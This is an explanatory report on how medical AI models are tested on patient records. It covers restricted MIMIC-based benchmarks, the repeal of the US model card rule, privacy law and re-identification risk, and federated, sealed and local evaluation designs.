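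The choice also affected the programs that run the test. An earlier benchmark, SD-Bench, used OpenAI's o4-mini as a gatekeeper, which gives the tested model findings on request. A gatekeeper has to read the patient's record, so the audit needed a local gatekeeper too.

Other teams used hosted models under special terms. *EarlyDx* (2026) introduces a benchmark of emergency department diagnoses built from MIMIC-IV. It tested GPT-5.5 through Azure with human review turned off, and Claude Opus 4.8 under a zero-retention agreement with Anthropic. It sent these models only the 6,975 test cases, and used local models for every step that involved the full set of records.

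Practice varies even among teams that use outside services. *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* (2024) used OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models through Azure and Anthropic's through Amazon Bedrock. *ClinicRealm* (2024), which compared language models with conventional prediction methods, also used Azure for OpenAI's models but ran DeepSeek's models through DeepSeek's own API, which was not among PhysioNet's 2023 suggestions.

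Running everything locally rules out hosted models and also some downloadable models that are too large for a laboratory's hardware. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need about 336 gigabytes of memory, more than many laboratories have. The audit's server had 96 gigabytes, spread across four 24-gigabyte graphics cards, and the largest models in the audit had 72 billion parameters.

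Du and colleagues' results give an idea of how much these limits matter. Their benchmark, PhysAssistBench, has 324 sessions built from MIMIC-IV admissions. In each session, a model assists a physician with four requests. It may have to look up a blood result, question a simulated patient, recommend a treatment or enter an order. A second model marks each reply against a checklist.

The table shows English-language scores for six of the 14 models tested. A session passes if the model meets at least 60% of the checklist on all four requests. The number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

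| Model | Type | Average checklist score | Sessions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Downloadable | 69.4% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hosted | 68.3% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Downloadable | 66.3% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Downloadable | 58.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Downloadable | 55.2% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Downloadable | 48.7% | 1.9% |

Leaving out the hosted models would not have lowered the best average score, but it would have removed the model that passed the most sessions. A laboratory that could run nothing larger than the 9-billion-parameter model would have reported a best score of 55.2%, 14 points below the top score. A reader might mistake this limit of the laboratory's hardware for the limit of current AI. Developers have since released newer versions of GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the difference between hosted and downloadable models may not be the same for those.

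### Benchmarks built from restricted records

A benchmark made from MIMIC records is subject to MIMIC's restrictions. In PhysAssistBench, language models wrote the physician's requests and the patient's replies based on real admissions, so Du and colleagues treat every session as derived from patient records and do not allow public redistribution.

The benchmark's code is open to everyone, but only people with an active MIMIC agreement can get the session files. Anyone who builds on the sessions must keep the same access conditions, so a team that translated the sessions into Spanish couldn't post the translation online.

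Du and colleagues release the models' outputs and scores openly because, they say, neither contains patient-level data. This claim is easier to defend for the scores than for the outputs. If a physician asks for a patient's latest potassium level, the correct output repeats a value from that patient's chart.

They also add their own rule that nobody may train the models under test on the sessions. This rule protects the test's validity more than the patients' privacy.

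Restrictions can also cover models trained on patient data. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) withholds its models trained on MIMIC notes, because such models can memorise patients' text and reproduce it. *EarlyDx* shares its models only with approved MIMIC users. Without that approval, an outsider can obtain neither the test cases nor the model that produced the published score.

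A derived benchmark also depends on the original data staying available. Either party can end the MIMIC agreement at any time, though the researcher's duties continue afterwards. If the hospital withdrew MIMIC-IV, new teams could no longer get the active agreement that PhysAssistBench requires. The code and old scores would still be online, but those teams couldn't run newer models on the same cases to check for improvement. Copies of an openly published data set would keep circulating after a withdrawal, which would allow newer models to be compared with older ones but would be bad for any patient someone had identified.

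### Leaked tests and closed tests

Restricted access can make a test more trustworthy, because it helps to keep the questions out of models' training data.

Suppose model A can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions, and has also memorised the answers to a random 20% of them. It scores

20% + 80% × 60% = 68%

Model B has never seen the questions and can solve 65%. Model A scores 3 points higher than B on the benchmark, although B is better by 5 points.

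Running a test can leak its questions. If a company stores the inputs and trains on them, as OpenAI once did, the questions may be in its next model's training data. A zero-retention agreement therefore protects both patients' privacy and the validity of later test results.

Gated access, in which users need approval, reduces leakage but doesn't prevent it. Approved researchers may train models on MIMIC, and many have. ClinicalBERT, for instance, was trained on MIMIC-III before researchers tested it as a de-identification tool on the same data set.

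Keeping a test completely private gives stronger protection, but then outsiders can't look for mistakes. Anyone can read the MedQA questions, so researchers were able to find that some of them refer to missing images. If a hospital's private benchmark has the same fault, only people with access to the benchmark can notice it.

MedHELM, a Stanford-led collection of medical tests for language models, contains 35 benchmarks, of which 14 are public, seven are gated and 14 are private (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025). According to the paper, the private ones are withheld for privacy and regulatory compliance, and to keep their data out of models' training sets.

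Bedi and colleagues worked with 29 clinicians to list an unusually broad set of 121 tasks, including administrative work such as identifying billing codes. Of the 13 benchmarks they created from scratch, 12 use electronic health records.

An outsider can run the 14 public benchmarks immediately and the seven gated ones after approval. The other 14 are private and make up 40% of the collection, enough to decide a close ranking. Bedi and colleagues ranked nine models, all now superseded, by the share of head-to-head comparisons each one won. DeepSeek R1 came first with 66% and o3-mini second with 64%. If two models were tied on the 21 benchmarks that outsiders can obtain, a 5-point lead on the private ones, which outsiders cannot check, would produce that 2-point difference (0.4 × 5 = 2).

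Cost is a smaller obstacle. Bedi and colleagues estimate that running all nine models on all 35 benchmarks costs at most about $11,700.

Developers can't simply submit a model for the private tests. According to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a Stanford research centre maintains the MedHELM leaderboard and tests selected models from major companies and laboratories. Some of the private data sets are available only to the organisations that own them. A small company can run its model on the public part using MedHELM's open code, but it can't produce a full score by itself.

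An organisation can reduce this conflict by keeping the cases sealed and running other people's models on them, as the organisers of the 2019 sepsis contest did.

### Tests that only vendors and their customers can run

To check a commercial model, a tester needs both the model and suitable patient records. The vendor has the model and may hold records from many hospitals. A hospital that has bought the model can use its own records to compare the model's alerts with what happened to its patients. A university researcher without a partner hospital often has neither the model nor the records, which is why *AI Gone Astray* had to build replicas of the Epic and Dascena sepsis models.

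Epic's first sepsis model was already in wide use by the time hospitals' tests gave much worse results than Epic's own figures. The hospitals could run those tests because they had the model and their own charts.

Vendors' figures aren't always too high. When four health systems tested Epic's second version, their results agreed with the company's. But a hospital that saw only the two sets of vendor figures could not have known which to trust.

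Sometimes outsiders learn how a vendor's system performs only by going to court. Medicare is running a pilot in six states in which AI systems help decide whether it will pay for a treatment. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes how the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of the pilot. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Medicare had not published this information, which is the kind a buyer would want. It doesn't give the AI's error rate, however, since the system may have been meant to pass doubtful requests to a person.

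### The end of the US model card rule

A hospital that can't test a model before buying it has to rely on what the vendor discloses. Since January 2025, a US rule has required developers of federally certified hospital record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool the software includes, such as a sepsis alert. These include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it and how well it performed.

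People call this list a model card. The California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification programme, has now repealed the requirement. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* originally proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revising seven others. One revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still abolishes the model card. The rule was published on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, with a few provisions following on 1 January 2027, according to GAO.

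The rule also ends a related duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. That duty required developers to review and update their risk management practices regularly (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

ONC argues that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also says that algorithm safety falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. HHS expects the whole package of changes to save $1.55 billion.

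Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, not clinicians at the bedside. Many decision-support tools also fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves the discrimination rule as their only federal safeguard.

The opponents have the better argument about who needs the information, but a model card can't replace an independent test, because its performance figures come from the developer. A card for Epic's first sepsis model could have listed Epic's own AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, with no indication that independent testers would measure 0.65. But it could also have shown where Epic had tested the model and on which patients, so that a small rural hospital could see whether any of the test sites resembled it.

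From 28 December, hospitals that want these facts will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing all 31 into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and may have no one on staff who knows what to ask for.

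## Whether looser privacy rules would make the tests valid

Looser privacy rules would let testers use fuller records from more patients, but would do little to fix tests that give misleading results for other reasons. They would also make it easier to identify patients.

### The case that law is the main obstacle

The most direct evidence comes from cases where a privacy restriction visibly changed the data. When the US Medicare and Medicaid agency withheld claims that mentioned addiction, the rate of inpatient hepatitis C diagnoses in researchers' files fell by more than half. Researchers could not have recovered the missing claims with more money or better software.

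*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) argues that exchanging data between institutions takes compatible formats, staff and computers as well as legal permission, but that the rest is useless if the exchange is unlawful. The paper suggests that this may be why genomics laboratories have adopted common standards faster than they have shared data. The argument shows that permission is necessary, but not that it is usually what is missing, because a lawful exchange also fails if the hospital has nobody to prepare the records.

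HIPAA lets hospitals pool de-identified files freely, so some versions of the argument overstate what the law forbids. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026), for example, states that HIPAA and the GDPR often prevent pooling records in one place.

Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, calls the HIPAA Privacy Rule a barrier to learning from patient records. He says in Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn’t Protect Our Privacy* (2021) that Stanford Hospital and other research institutions spend millions of dollars a year on de-identification, which still can't guarantee privacy. He would leave the identifiers in and protect records used for research the same way as records used for care. The article says hospitals must de-identify records before using them for research, but HIPAA also allows research with limited data sets or review board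 waivers. Neither route allows open publication, so his complaint applies more strongly to a public benchmark than to a study inside one hospital.

### What data holders and users report

In *Why Do Data Users Say Health Care Data Are Difficult to Use?*, a survey of 118 people, 44.9% named conflicts with the law as a major obstacle and 42.4% named data standardization, a difference of three people. Users may also not know the real reason a hospital turned them down.

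In *Waiting for data*, Mello, Triantis and colleagues (2020) surveyed US university officials who negotiate data use agreements. The 59 officials identified slow replies from their own researchers and administrators' workload as the two biggest barriers to reaching agreements, according to Research Professional News' *Inefficiencies in crafting data use agreements are a bigger problem than ‘overlawyering’*. The survey covered all fields, so medical records may be harder to obtain than these answers suggest.

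Privacy was still among the most common and serious subjects of dispute, along with indemnification, which settles who pays if something goes wrong. *Data use agreements, and university research policies regarding restrictions on publication* (2021) quotes the study's finding that negotiators at 13 of 48 universities had walked away from a deal over indemnification. Times Higher Education's *Academics frustrated by delays in releasing research data* (2020) reports that some researchers had to cancel projects because companies demanded elaborate security for very low-risk data.

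Institutions also add their own rules. *Can I have your data?* explains that US law doesn't require a data use agreement for records de-identified under HIPAA, but that some institutions insist on one anyway. Sachinidis, Albrecht and Hengstler (2026), in *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data*, report that three research groups recently told their journal that internal rules prevented them from providing individual patients' data. The journal now asks authors who cite such rules to show them to the editors.

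Data holders may also withhold data out of self-interest. Swiss experts interviewed for *Sensing the (digital) pulse* said that some might refuse a request because they wouldn't automatically become co-authors. Others may want to keep a data set to themselves after working to build it, according to *Machine learning for healthcare that matters*.

### Comparisons between countries

For *Attitudes towards data access and sharing health data for research* (2025), Varhol, Robinson and colleagues interviewed 11 people who manage health data at nine Australian organisations. One of them has to consider as many as four state laws before releasing anything. Complex requests could take up to 12 months, and one interviewee described waits of more than two years for data from a state health department. The interviewees also mentioned damage to reputation, managers who didn't understand the data, and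 colleagues who were territorial about it.

Varhol and colleagues conclude that data managers generally understand their duty of confidentiality, and that sharing is difficult because states regulate and interpret that duty differently. If that is right, uniform rules could speed up sharing without being looser. Canada has a similar problem with its provinces.

The Australian interviewees praised the UK's centralised systems and New Zealand's national data standards. But a participant in *Implementation of a “real‐world” learning health system* said an English programme took 12 months to get its ethics approvals and agreements signed. In Thailand, the experts interviewed for *Challenges and Opportunities for Data Sharing Related to Artificial Intelligence Tools* mentioned paper records, incompatible formats and lack of staff time.

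Similar delays under such different laws suggest that strict rules aren't the whole explanation. Hospitals under the same law also differ in what they share. Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston shares its records through the MIMIC database, while most US hospitals share nothing comparable. Amsterdam has an intensive care database despite the GDPR.

None of these studies measured how much more data would become available if the law changed, and a list of obstacles can't show it. In an invented example, 100 hospitals could contribute to a benchmark. The law stops 50 of them, lack of staff stops 60, and 30 of these hospitals face both problems, so only 20 contribute. Removing only the legal obstacle would raise the number to 40, because the 30 hospitals with both problems would still lack staff. Paying only for staff would raise it to 50, and doing both would raise it to 100. Half the hospitals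 could therefore truthfully blame the law, even though changing the law alone would bring in only 20 of those 50.

### Tests the law already allows

HIPAA already lets a hospital check an AI tool on its own complete records as part of health care operations. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74% for bias. Only 71% said they had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% for bias.

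Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to run these checks than large, urban hospitals and those in multi-hospital systems. HIPAA applies equally to all of them, so differences in money and staff are more likely to explain the gap. The figures are self-reported and don't show how thorough the checks were. AI use is also spreading quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025.

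A test also needs correct answers, and looser rules wouldn't supply them. The record may be enough to show whether a patient died, but doctors have to judge whether a treatment plan was sensible. If two doctors each spend 15 minutes on each of 5,000 charts, they need 2,500 hours in total, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Exam questions come with an answer key, which makes them attractive even to a developer who could get records.

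### A gap of 61 points without hospital records

The randomised trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed shows how large a gap can be when a test uses no hospital records. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written cases. Participants had to imagine having the symptoms, name the conditions that might explain them and choose what kind of care to seek. Three doctors settled the text of the cases and the right level of care, and four others listed the relevant conditions.

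Three groups could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now superseded. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. The fourth group did better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The fourth group and the chatbot users did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care.

Raman and colleagues divided the fall in accuracy into steps:

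| What the test measures | Relevant condition named | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads a complete case written by doctors | 95% | – |
| The model reads a single message written by a lay person | 83% | 12 points |
| The model has a conversation with a lay person | 64% | 19 points |
| The lay person gives the final answer | 34% | 30 points |

The first two drops total 31 points and come from how the test was built. A better benchmark could include patients' own wording and whole conversations. The remaining 30 points come from what people did after the conversation, which a benchmark that scores only the model's replies can't measure.

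The conversations may explain why both parts are so large. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them closely, and in 16 the first message left out necessary information. Across all the conversations, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so users had to pick out the right ones. Simulated patients, used in place of the participants, did not reproduce the problem. They named a relevant condition 61% of the time and struggled with different cases than real people did.

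The size of each step depends on the order in which Raman and colleagues made the changes. They changed the wording first and then added the conversation. Suppose they had added the conversation first, keeping the doctors' wording, and accuracy had fallen from 95% to 70%. The conversation would then account for 25 points and the wording for the other 6. The total would still be 31, because both orders start at 95% and end at 64%, but only if the human decision comes last. If people had first made decisions using the model's answers to the doctors' complete cases, that step might have lowered accuracy by more or less than 30 points.

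The split also depends on the measure. Bean and colleagues found that models mentioned a relevant condition at some point in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. With the average of about 69% in place of 64%, the test would account for about 26 points and people's decisions for about 35.

The trial can't show what hospital records would add, because every step starts from a written case. To find out, researchers would have to give the same models written cases and real charts for the same conditions, and keep everything else the same. Raman and colleagues discuss Hager and colleagues' study of MIMIC-IV patients, but it used different models and a different task, so its results can't simply be added to the 61 points. The proportions also don't carry over to other kinds of medical AI, such as a sepsis alarm, which doesn't talk to patients. Raman and colleagues present their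 figures as an illustration from one trial.

The trial shows that researchers can sometimes collect the missing data without a change in the law. The participants gave informed consent and received £2.25 each. These payments came to about £2,900, which excludes the cost of the doctors' and researchers' time.

### What de-identified notes still reveal

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how much privacy Safe Harbor provides for free text in *Paradox of De-identification*. They studied 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York health system, after software had removed the identifiers. A language model could still infer a patient's sex more than 99.7% of the time. It predicted which part of the city a patient came from with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.83 on the original notes. It reached 0.59 when given only the diagnosis, a little better than the 0.5 expected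 by chance.

Jiang and colleagues then estimated how often an attacker could name the right patient. The highest rate was 0.34%, about 37 times the 0.0091% for the best guess made without the notes. At that rate, an attacker would correctly name roughly 170 people in a data set the size of MIMIC-IV. More than 99% of the names would be wrong, and the attacker would need other information to know which were right.

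The real risk may be lower. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had a complete list of the hospital's patients and suitable notes to learn from. Safe Harbor allows notes to keep some of the inferred traits, such as sex and the year of the note. The study used Philter, which found only 91.5% of identifiers in Burkin's test on nursing notes, so some clues may have come from identifiers it missed.

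The rate may also be higher, because Jiang and colleagues used a small, old language model and did not use social media or web searches. It is also an average, and patients with rare diseases are easier to recognise than those with common ones. The study covers only one health system, so the rate could differ elsewhere.

Some ways of loosening the rules would add far more privacy risk than others. Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that sex, date of birth and ZIP code together can single out more than 87% of people in the United States. Testing a model over time requires admission dates but rarely exact birth dates.

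Jiang and colleagues blame Safe Harbor's survival partly on money. De-identified notes are part of a multibillion-dollar market, so hospitals have little reason to adopt safer methods that cost more or make the notes less useful. The same market could discourage open benchmarks, because hospitals have a reason not to give away records they can sell.

### Risk and actual harm

Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, respond to concerns about re-identification by arguing that demonstrating a risk is different from finding people who have been harmed. They searched more than 10,000 US news sources for stories about re-identification between September 2016 and September 2021. Of the 186 stories they found, 23 discussed an actual case, and none of those cases involved health data.

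Supporters of data sharing argue that sharing less would also cause harm, mainly by keeping patients in poorer countries out of the data. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* adds that nobody is known to have re-identified a patient in the MIMIC dataset since its first release in 1996.

This record is reassuring but limited. A company that secretly matched records to names would have no reason to tell the press. MIMIC's users must also apply for access and promise not to identify anyone, so its history supports controlled sharing more than open publication. Leo Anthony Celi, one of Seastedt's co-authors, also works at the laboratory that maintains MIMIC.

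At least one real case fell outside the search. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* describes how a Canadian broadcaster obtained a government database of drug reactions and identified a 26-year-old woman by matching her record to published obituaries. The broadcaster contacted her family and used her death in a news story.

Sachinidis and colleagues say that a published laboratory table can harm someone only if a reader works out which row belongs to that person, learns something new from it, and can use it against them. They consider this very unlikely for common laboratory values in a large study, and much more plausible for a small study of a rare or stigmatised disease.

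Hospitals have better evidence for fearing ordinary data breaches. Seastedt and colleagues found that hacking accounted for 72% of reported US health data breaches over two years, and that 93% affected servers. Staff can cause breaches too. In October 2026, Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded patient data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). Shah's proposal to leave identifiers in research records would put identifiable data on more computers and give more people access to it.

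### Effects on patients' trust

Looser rules could also make the records less accurate. *Patient and Public Willingness to Share Personal Health Data*, a systematic review, found that privacy and security were the most common concerns about sharing, and that these concerns lead some patients to withhold relevant information from their doctors. If a man hides his drinking, his chart will list him as a non-drinker. A model that correctly detects an alcohol problem from his blood results will then appear wrong.

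Patients can also withdraw their records. Many in England did so in 2021 after the government announced a central database of general practice records, so a plan to widen access removed more patients from the data. In *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, UK focus groups had doubts about anonymisation and worried about breaches and misuse.

Stricter rules also have a drawback. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a US campaign group unrelated to Epic Systems, wants organisations that collect health data to get patients' explicit consent before de-identifying their records to develop AI. If the same rule applied to test sets, many patients would probably be missing because they never replied to the consent request, as happened with most mothers in the opt-in group of the Australian consent trial.

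## Ways to test on real records without releasing them

Outsiders can test a model on patient records without receiving copies. Usually the tester either sends the model to the data holder or works on a computer that the data holder controls, and receives only the scores. The hospital still needs a legal basis, because running models on charts for a shared benchmark is research. But nobody has to prepare the records for public release, so a test can use real dates and, with the right approval, complete notes.

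| Design | What moves | Where the records stay | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-to-data | The developer's model | One hospital | Overall scores | Covers one hospital's patients |
| Federated evaluation | Copies of the model | Several hospitals | Scores from each hospital | Every hospital has to prepare its own records |
| Sealed test set | The records, once, to a custodian; then each model | The custodian | Scores | The cases grow old |
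| Secure processing environment | The tester's code | The data holder's system | Checked tables and scores | Long waits and limited computing power |
| Local testing | The vendor's tool | The hospital that will use it | Often nothing | Other hospitals rarely learn the result |

### Sending the model to one hospital

The first design is called model-to-data. Bergquist, Schaffter and Yan (2023), in *Evaluation of crowdsourced mortality prediction models*, describe a contest that used it, the EHR DREAM challenge of 2019 and 2020. Teams had to predict which patients of the University of Washington's health system would die within 180 days of their last visit. The university had records on 1.3 million patients, without names or other identifiers, in a common format for hospital data called OMOP. Each entry went through four steps:

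1. The team packed its program into a container, a bundle of software that runs the same way on any computer.
2. The organisers ran the container on synthetic records and sent back any error messages, which could reveal nothing about real patients.
3. They moved working containers to a secure server with no internet connection. There the program learned from some of the real records and made predictions for others.
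4. The team received two accuracy scores. The organisers kept the trained model and all the logs from the real data.

Twenty-five teams from ten countries submitted working programs. In the practice rounds, the best AUROC was 0.979. For the final, the organisers tested the programs on records from 168,708 patients who had visited during 2019, after the training records ended. The team that had led the practice rounds finished tenth, and the winner scored 0.947. The teams' AUROC fell by 0.069 on average. The winning team had given recent patients more weight in training, and its score fell the least. The organisers could run this test because they knew when each patient had visited, which outside users of MIMIC don't know.

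They could also compare the models' accuracy across groups of patients. Every model was more accurate for women than for men. Some were more accurate for white patients than for Black patients, and others were less accurate, although the same training data was available for all of them.

Each program had ten hours to run on a server without graphics processors. That ruled out deep learning and would rule out any large language model today. The contest also covered only one health system, so it could not show whether a model would work elsewhere.

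A later contest on COVID-19, described in *A Continuously Benchmarked and Crowdsourced Challenge for Rapid Development and Evaluation*, used the same approach with records that the organisers regularly updated. It had 482 participants. Their models were highly accurate overall, but checks on subgroups and on later patients revealed limitations and bias.

### Sending the model to many hospitals

In federated evaluation, several hospitals run the same model on their own records and share only the results. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) introduced MedPerf, the best-known platform for this.

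In MedPerf, a committee first defines the medical task, the patients to include and the scoring rules. It supplies one software container that prepares a hospital's data and another that calculates the scores, and each developer supplies a container with a trained model. Staff at each hospital download the containers, prepare and label their records, and run the model on their own computers. They look at the results and decide whether to upload them. The central server stores the uploaded results and a list of which models have run on which data sets, but it never receives patient data.

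The largest test so far was a contest in which 32 hospitals on six continents ran 41 models that outline brain tumours on scans. MedPerf's developers also ran four smaller pilots, only one of which used private data.

Federated evaluation poses less risk to patients' privacy than federated learning, in which hospitals train a model together and repeatedly exchange updates to it. Karargyris and colleagues point out that a score generally contains far less information than an update. Hospitals can also evaluate a model without a federated platform. The four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model each worked on their own records and compared results.

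How the organisers combine the results matters. Suppose three hospitals test a model and report these figures:

| Hospital | Patients | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 400 | 5% |
| B | 1,500 | 75 | 5% |
| C | 500 | 125 | 25% |
| All three | 10,000 | 600 | 6% |

The model is wrong about one patient in four at hospital C, but the pooled error rate is only 6% because C has just 5% of the patients. Averaging the three hospitals' error rates gives 11.7%, which indicates a problem but doesn't show which hospital has it.

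Hospital C could also withhold its result, since MedPerf requires the hospital's approval before uploading it. The pooled error rate would then fall to 5% (475 errors among 9,500 patients). The organisers can prevent this by agreeing in advance to publish every hospital's figures, under code letters if necessary, and to state how many hospitals withheld theirs.

AUROCs can't be added up like error counts, because an AUROC for all 10,000 patients would require comparing patients at hospital A with patients at hospital C. A federated test therefore normally gives a separate AUROC for each hospital, which is also more useful to a buyer.

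### Sealed test sets

A neutral organisation can also collect the records, keep them secret and test everyone's models on them, as the organisers of the 2019 sepsis contest did.

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) is a permanent resource for testing AI on unreleased medical scans. It publishes most of its de-identified scans in an open collection and reserves the rest, which developers can't download, for independent tests of finished systems. A branch of the US National Institutes of Health funds MIDRC, and staff from three professional societies in radiology and medical physics help run it, according to the acknowledgements in *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness* (2023).

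A custodian like this has no product to sell, and it can ensure that the hidden cases resemble the relevant patients. But hospitals still have to release their records to the custodian, so they usually de-identify them first, which removes some details that a test might need. The cases also become outdated unless hospitals keep sending new ones.

Some tests share their questions but keep the correct answers secret. *MedBench v4* (2025) describes a Chinese testing service for medical language models. The service can send randomly chosen questions to a hosted model over an encrypted connection, or developers can download a random set of questions, run their model privately and upload its replies. The correct answers stay on the service's server, and the service limits how often anyone can submit.

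This makes cheating harder, but it wouldn't protect patients if the questions came from real charts, because the questions would still leave the organization that holds the records. A custodian of real records has to run the model on its own computers or send the text to a host under a strict contract.

### Secure environments and commercial networks

In a secure processing environment, testers bring their model to the data holder's system and take out only checked results. The European Health Data Space will use these environments for most tests on pseudonymised records. Unlike the teams in EHR DREAM, testers can see the cases, so they might find that a model missed a patient's sepsis because a blood result arrived six hours late. The disadvantages are the wait for a permit and the limits of the computers inside. Testers normally can't use a hosted language model there, because its developer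 won't hand over a copy and the environment blocks outside connections.

Companies and large hospitals have built similar commercial networks. Mayo Clinic Platform_Connect links eight health systems in seven countries, including hospitals in Israel, Canada, Kenya and South Korea. *Mayo Clinic and Einstein Hospital Israelita Partner to Expand Mayo Clinic Platform_Connect* (Pennic, 2026) reports that each member keeps control of its own de-identified data, and that developers can test their algorithms on different populations before selling them. The newest member, Einstein in Brazil, has finished the technical preparation for such studies.

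A network like this could solve much of the geographic problem with MIMIC. But Mayo has an interest in the outcome. The platform's president, John Halamka, presents the network as a way to develop and deploy AI products faster, and the network depends on developers continuing to use it. A hospital that receives a favourable report from such a network should ask who paid for the test, who chose the sites and whether the developer could have kept a bad result private.

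The members are also mostly large, leading hospitals, so a good result may be weak evidence of how well the AI would work at a small rural hospital. Their data are de-identified, and altered dates and missing words can still make the test less reliable.

### Testing at the hospital that will use the tool

A hospital can best learn how a tool performs on its own patients by running the tests itself, and HIPAA makes this easy. It can test in stages.

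A hospital first runs the tool on past records, then silently on current patients, without showing staff the predictions. The silent run reveals faults that a test on past records can miss. For instance, a past record may list a blood result under the time when the nurse took the sample, though the laboratory reported it two hours later. A test on that record would give the tool the result earlier than it would have been available in practice.

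*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* describes tests of this kind for a model that predicts at admission whether a patient will die in hospital. The researchers tested it on past records, at other sites, and then live through a connection to the hospital's working record system. They used only information available by the time a doctor ordered the admission.

The hospital can then switch the tool on for some patients or wards and compare their outcomes with those of the rest. Raman and colleagues recommend a similar order for language models, in which testers first collect a small sample of real conversations and check whether the model handles them well enough. Testers then run studies of people's decisions, or randomised trials, only for questions they can't answer from conversations.

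A 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues, summarised by Raman and colleagues, shows why the last stage matters. Language models advised health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their diagnoses and test orders, and notes written with the models' help got better ratings. But the workers became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. The researchers could establish this because they had on-site doctors and laboratory results for comparison.

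A tool is harder to test after adoption because its use changes the outcomes it is supposed to predict. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without an alarm. The alarm flags 60 of them, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 20 of those 60. The records then show 80 patients with sepsis, 40 of whom were flagged, and the 20 patients whose sepsis was prevented look like false alarms. As a result, the alarm's sensitivity appears to be 50% instead of 60%.

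A fault in a model also takes longer to detect when a hospital has few cases. At a hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month, a model with 60% sensitivity will catch 12 on average. If its sensitivity falls to 40%, it will catch about eight, but a model whose sensitivity is still 60% will also catch eight or fewer in roughly one month out of 18. After six months and 120 cases, the difference is clear. A hospital with two cases a month would need five years to reach 120 cases.

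Many hospitals lack the equipment for such tests. The Center for Connected Medicine, part of the Pittsburgh health system UPMC, and the research firm KLAS surveyed leaders at 27 health systems. *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 92% test AI tools before using them, but only 44% have a dedicated data environment for doing so, such as a copy of the live record system. Seventeen respondents complained of relying on spreadsheets and other manual work, and 11 complained of a shortage of staff or resources.

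The sample is small, so even if KLAS had chosen the 27 at random, the true share with a testing environment could be anywhere from about 28% to 63%. Health systems that answer a survey on AI governance may also be better prepared than the rest.

In a federated evaluation, even a small hospital has to extract its records, label them and run the software. Unless somebody pays for the staff time, federated tests will leave out many of the hospitals that never release data.

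### Records that don't match

Hospital C's error rate of 25% may come from how it records and labels data rather than from its patients. C might record temperatures in Fahrenheit when the model expects Celsius, or define sepsis differently, which can change the error rate even if the predictions stay the same.

Common formats such as OMOP help, but they can't supply information that a hospital never recorded. *Assessment of a Clinical Trial–Derived Survival Model* tested a model for advanced prostate cancer, built on clinical trial data in an earlier DREAM contest, on hospital records. Of the model's 101 inputs, ten were missing from the records, including a rating of how well patients could manage daily life. Seven more were recorded too inconsistently to use. The model's score, a version of the AUROC that covers several points in time, fell from 0.768 to 0.722. Retraining the model on the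 hospital's records with the remaining 84 inputs raised the score to 0.762. The scores varied widely between subsets of patients, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

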